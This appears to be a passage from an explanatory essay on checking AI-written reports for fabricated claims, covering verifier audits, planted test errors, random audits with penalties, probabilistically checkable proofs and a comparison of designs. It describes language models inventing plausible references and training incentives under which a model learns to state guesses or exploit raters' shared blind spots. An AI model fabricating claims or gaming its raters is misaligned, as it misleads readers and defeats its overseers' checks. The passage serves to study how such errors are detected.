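- In 22.4% the verifier was right and the expert changed a wrong verdict.
- In 5.6% the verifier was right and the expert stayed wrong.
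- In 13.3% the verifier was wrong and the expert kept a correct verdict.
- In 2.8% the verifier was wrong and misled an expert who had been right.
- In 11.2% both were wrong.

These experts were much better at weighing arguments than at finding errors unaided. The verifier wrongly contradicted a correct expert on about 23 claims, and the expert gave way on only four. The larger problem was the 16 claims that both got wrong, which made up more than half of the 28 errors left after the first audit. Auditing disagreements can't correct these errors because the expert and the verifier agree. Only a verifier that makes different mistakes can reveal them. When AI agents did the auditing instead, a weaker agent auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. This suggests that the evidence the verifiers find limits the result more than the auditor's skill does.

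No group of experts rechecked the claims without a verifier's arguments, so some of the improvement may have come just from taking a second look. Skipping some disagreements did little harm if most were still audited. In a replay of the data, accuracy reached 89.5% when a random three-quarters of the disagreements were audited, but only 76.2% when a quarter were.

A reader with time to check five claims can't do the first round, which covers every claim, but two verifiers could take the place of the expert and the challenger. Suppose each verifier flags 80% of fabrications and 8% of accurate claims, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would flag 96% of fabrications, and the reader would have about eight claims to review in the 40-claim report. If the verifiers share blind spots, as language models tend to, they will flag fewer fabrications.

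### Planting claims with known answers

Unlike these designs, hidden test claims show how good the human checker is, because the share of planted errors that a checker rejects is an estimate of their catch rate. The tests take fairly little work to make, since whoever alters a sentence only has to confirm that the change introduced an error.

A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of one checker's catch rate. If a checker catches 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, it runs from 50% to 70%. An organisation can collect 100 such tests over several months, but they won't fit in a single report.

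Planted errors also help to estimate how many real fabrications remain. Suppose a checker catches six of ten planted errors in a set of reports, along with three real fabrications. If real and planted errors are equally hard to spot, those three are about 60% of the real total, so there were about five and about two remain. The estimate is very rough with numbers this small, but without planted errors the checker would have no estimate.

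Airports have used the idea for years. Their X-ray machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real luggage, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Security officers get immediate feedback and a running hit rate. If an officer's hit rate is too low, EU rules at many airports require the officer to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. At the European airport in the study, officers caught an average of 88% of the added items.

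That figure probably makes them look better than they are, because some of the images look fake. An officer who learns to spot bad image editing will score well without getting better at finding bombs. When 51 officers rated a sample of 600 images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images of loose items in trays, but only 8% of images of bags.

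*Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that American airports had submitted incomplete data from these tests in every year from 2009 to 2014. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, later analysed several months of data and concluded that the projected images were effective at keeping officers vigilant but of little use for designing training. The report also describes covert tests, in which people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 the TSA decided that earlier results from one such programme were unreliable and had probably made officers look better than they were.

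The evidence that planted targets improve detection comes mainly from laboratories. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched screens of letters for a rare target. The experimenters mixed in extra screens that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. Detection of the real targets improved in all four experiments, rising from 68% to 76% in one of them, and false alarms stayed rare. Most of the benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, since planted targets helped even when the students got no feedback. The paper also cites research in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted image projection, though detailed results from such systems are classified.

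The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. In one experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that this happened because people looked first at shapes similar to the target that appeared most often in the extra screens. If this carries over to text, a checker whose tests are all invented references will become good at noticing invented references but may still overlook a missing age limit.

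*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* is less encouraging. It compared planting extra targets with the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram, at an equal workload. Students searched images for simulated tumours, and planting raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. The students then found more of the targets that had not been planted but also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to answer "present" without clearly becoming better at telling targets from other shapes. Each experiment had only 14 first-line observers. For someone checking a medical report, being more willing to suspect claims may be what is needed, provided that they then look up each suspected claim.

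Being tested doesn't guarantee good work, as the PhD students' low first scores show, and the tests take time. A reader working alone needs software to plant false claims, and it must reliably remove all of them afterwards, or the check will add errors to the report.

### Random audits with penalties

Tax inspectors examine few returns, but the threat of a fine can keep many unaudited taxpayers honest. Random checks of a text could work in the same way and prevent errors as well as find them.

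Suppose an author considers inventing one of the 40 claims. The invention is worth G to the author if nobody notices, and costs a penalty F if somebody does. A reader checks five claims at random with a catch rate of 0.6, so the chance of detection is

d = (5/40) × 0.6 = 0.075

On average, fabricating earns (1 − d)G − dF. This is negative, and honesty pays better, if

F > G × (1 − d)/d

With d at 0.075, the penalty must be more than 12.3 times the gain.

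| Claims in report | Claims checked | Catch rate | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 0.6 | 12.3 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.6 | 25.7 |

A penalty of about 12 times the gain is reasonable if discovery would end a career. But the checks have to be unpredictable, because an author who knows that readers look up famous names and working links can invent something else without risk. The penalty also has to fall only on real fabrications. If the checker wrongly rejects 2% of accurate claims, an honest author fails a five-claim audit nearly 10% of the time. With a penalty of 12.3 times the gain, that author would lose more on average than a dishonest one gains from an undetected fabrication. Someone therefore has to confirm each finding before imposing the penalty.

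The calculation assumes an author who knows that the claim is false and weighs the odds of being caught. A language model that fills a gap in its memory with a plausible title usually isn't weighing those odds, and a reader has no way to fine it. Penalties can still influence the people who sign the report. A journal that bans authors for invented references gives them a reason to check their lists before submitting.

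Developers can apply penalties during training, where a lower reward makes similar answers less likely in future. But the model then faces a different decision. It is often unsure whether a claim is true, and it can either state the claim or leave it out. Suppose a claim that passes earns a reward of 1, a claim caught as false costs F, and leaving the claim out earns nothing. If the claim is true with probability r, stating it earns on average

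1 − (1 − r) × d × (1 + F)

At a penalty of 12.3, d × (1 + F) equals 1, so the average reward is r, and training would favour stating any claim that has any chance of being true. For silence to be the better option whenever the model is less than 50% sure, the penalty has to be about 26 times the reward. For a threshold of 90%, it has to be about 132 times. A penalty large enough to deter deliberate lying can therefore be far too small to discourage guessing.

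Penalties this large cause other problems. One mistaken verdict by a rater would outweigh more than 100 good claims, and a model might learn to leave out everything obscure. The penalty can work well only if the model's internal states distinguish knowledge from guesses. And if raters keep missing the same kinds of error, training will still reward those errors. Raising d, for instance by having a verifier check every claim in training, is usually more practical than continuing to raise F.

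### Proofs in which one error shows up everywhere

In one format, a few random checks are enough however long the document is. This works because the format spreads each piece of information over the whole document, which ordinary text does not do.

In a simple case, an author has 40 numbers to publish. Placed at fixed positions on a graph, they determine exactly one polynomial curve of degree 39 or less, and the author publishes 4,000 points on that curve instead. Two different curves of this kind can meet at no more than 39 points, so changing one of the original numbers alters at least 3,961 of the 4,000 points. Someone who compares one random point with the correct curve will notice the change at least 99% of the time, while checking one random number from the original list would reveal it 2.5% of the time.

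A *probabilistically checkable proof* builds on encodings like this one, and the checker doesn't need a correct copy for comparison. The author writes a mathematical proof in a long, highly redundant code. The checker reads a few randomly chosen symbols and tests whether they fit together under fixed rules. A properly encoded proof of a true theorem always passes, while anything the author writes for a false theorem fails at least half the time. A checker who runs ten independent tests would therefore accept a false theorem less than one time in 1,000. In the early 1990s, computer scientists showed that such a code exists for a very broad class of mathematical statements, and that the number of symbols to read doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

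Prose has almost none of this redundancy. If the report on the blood-pressure drug gives the fall as 18 points instead of 8, its other 39 claims can stay the same. The report can also credit Harmon and Lee with a study they never ran, and nothing else in it has to change.

Encoding the finished report wouldn't help, because the code would preserve the fabrications and could expose only later changes. Probabilistically checkable proofs work because fixed rules determine whether each step of a proof is valid, and there are none for establishing whether a trial took place. At best, an encoded report could prove that its conclusions follow from its premises, which might include an invented study.

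Some documents include redundant information that helps expose errors. Bookkeepers enter every transaction in two accounts, so a mistake in one puts the totals out of balance. A report on a trial could likewise give the number of patients and the average result for each age group, so that anyone who altered the overall average would have to alter other figures to match. This makes isolated slips easier to notice, but it does little against a wholly invented study, because a model can make up figures for each age group that agree with the overall average. Debate gets around the problem by having an opponent search the text and direct the judge to one claim.

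### Comparing the designs on the 40-claim report

The table applies the main designs to the report with 40 claims and two fabrications. It assumes that mistakes are independent and that a reader removes every fabrication they recognise.

| Design | Claims reviewed | Reader's catch rate | Fabrications left, on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random checks | 5 | 0.6 | 1.85 | 0.5% |
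| Five riskiest claims, ranked as well as U-Lens ranks passages | 5 | 0.6 | 1.57 | 4% |
| Every claim | 40 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Flags that find 80% of fabrications | 4.6 | 0.6 | 1.04 | 23% |
| Flags that find 80% of fabrications | 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 52% |
| Flags that find 90% of fabrications | 5.6 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 66% |

Five random checks have a 12.5% chance of including each of the two fabrications, and the reader recognises a fabrication in 60% of the cases where it is checked. The checks therefore remove 2 × 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.15 fabrications on average and leave 1.85. In the last row, a verifier flags each fabrication 90% of the time and the reader confirms 90% of the flagged fabrications. This removes 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62 on average and leaves 0.38.

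The number of claims to review depends on false alarms. If the verifier in the last row also flags 10% of the 38 accurate claims, the reader has an average of 5.6 claims to review, of which 1.8 are fabricated and 3.8 are accurate. That is slightly more work than five random checks, though somebody also has to pay for the verifier to examine all 40 claims. If the reader wrongly rejects one in ten of the accurate claims they review, the report also loses about 0.4 accurate claims.

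Both 90% figures are optimistic. The best verifier tested by Huang and colleagues performed about as well as the verifier in the two rows before the last one. Their experts had a catch rate well below 0.9 when working alone, and the 90.9% they reached after three audits includes accurate claims they accepted.

Readers may catch a larger share of the false claims they check when the claims are flagged than when they are chosen at random. About a third of the flagged claims are false, compared with 5% of the whole report, so fabrications are no longer rare. The reader can also see the evidence against each claim. Showing each flagged claim alone beside its source might help too, since accurate claims did not make a false one more believable when they came from a different speaker. But a reader who finds that two out of three flags are false alarms may start to dismiss the flags.

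Anyone who relies on the last row should therefore measure both rates, which takes checks beyond the 5.6. Planted fabrications can test the verifier and the reader together. If the verifier flags 90 of 100 planted fabrications, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is 82% to 95%. Checking one random unflagged claim per report also helps catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Even if both rates are 90%, about one such report in three will still contain at least one fabrication.
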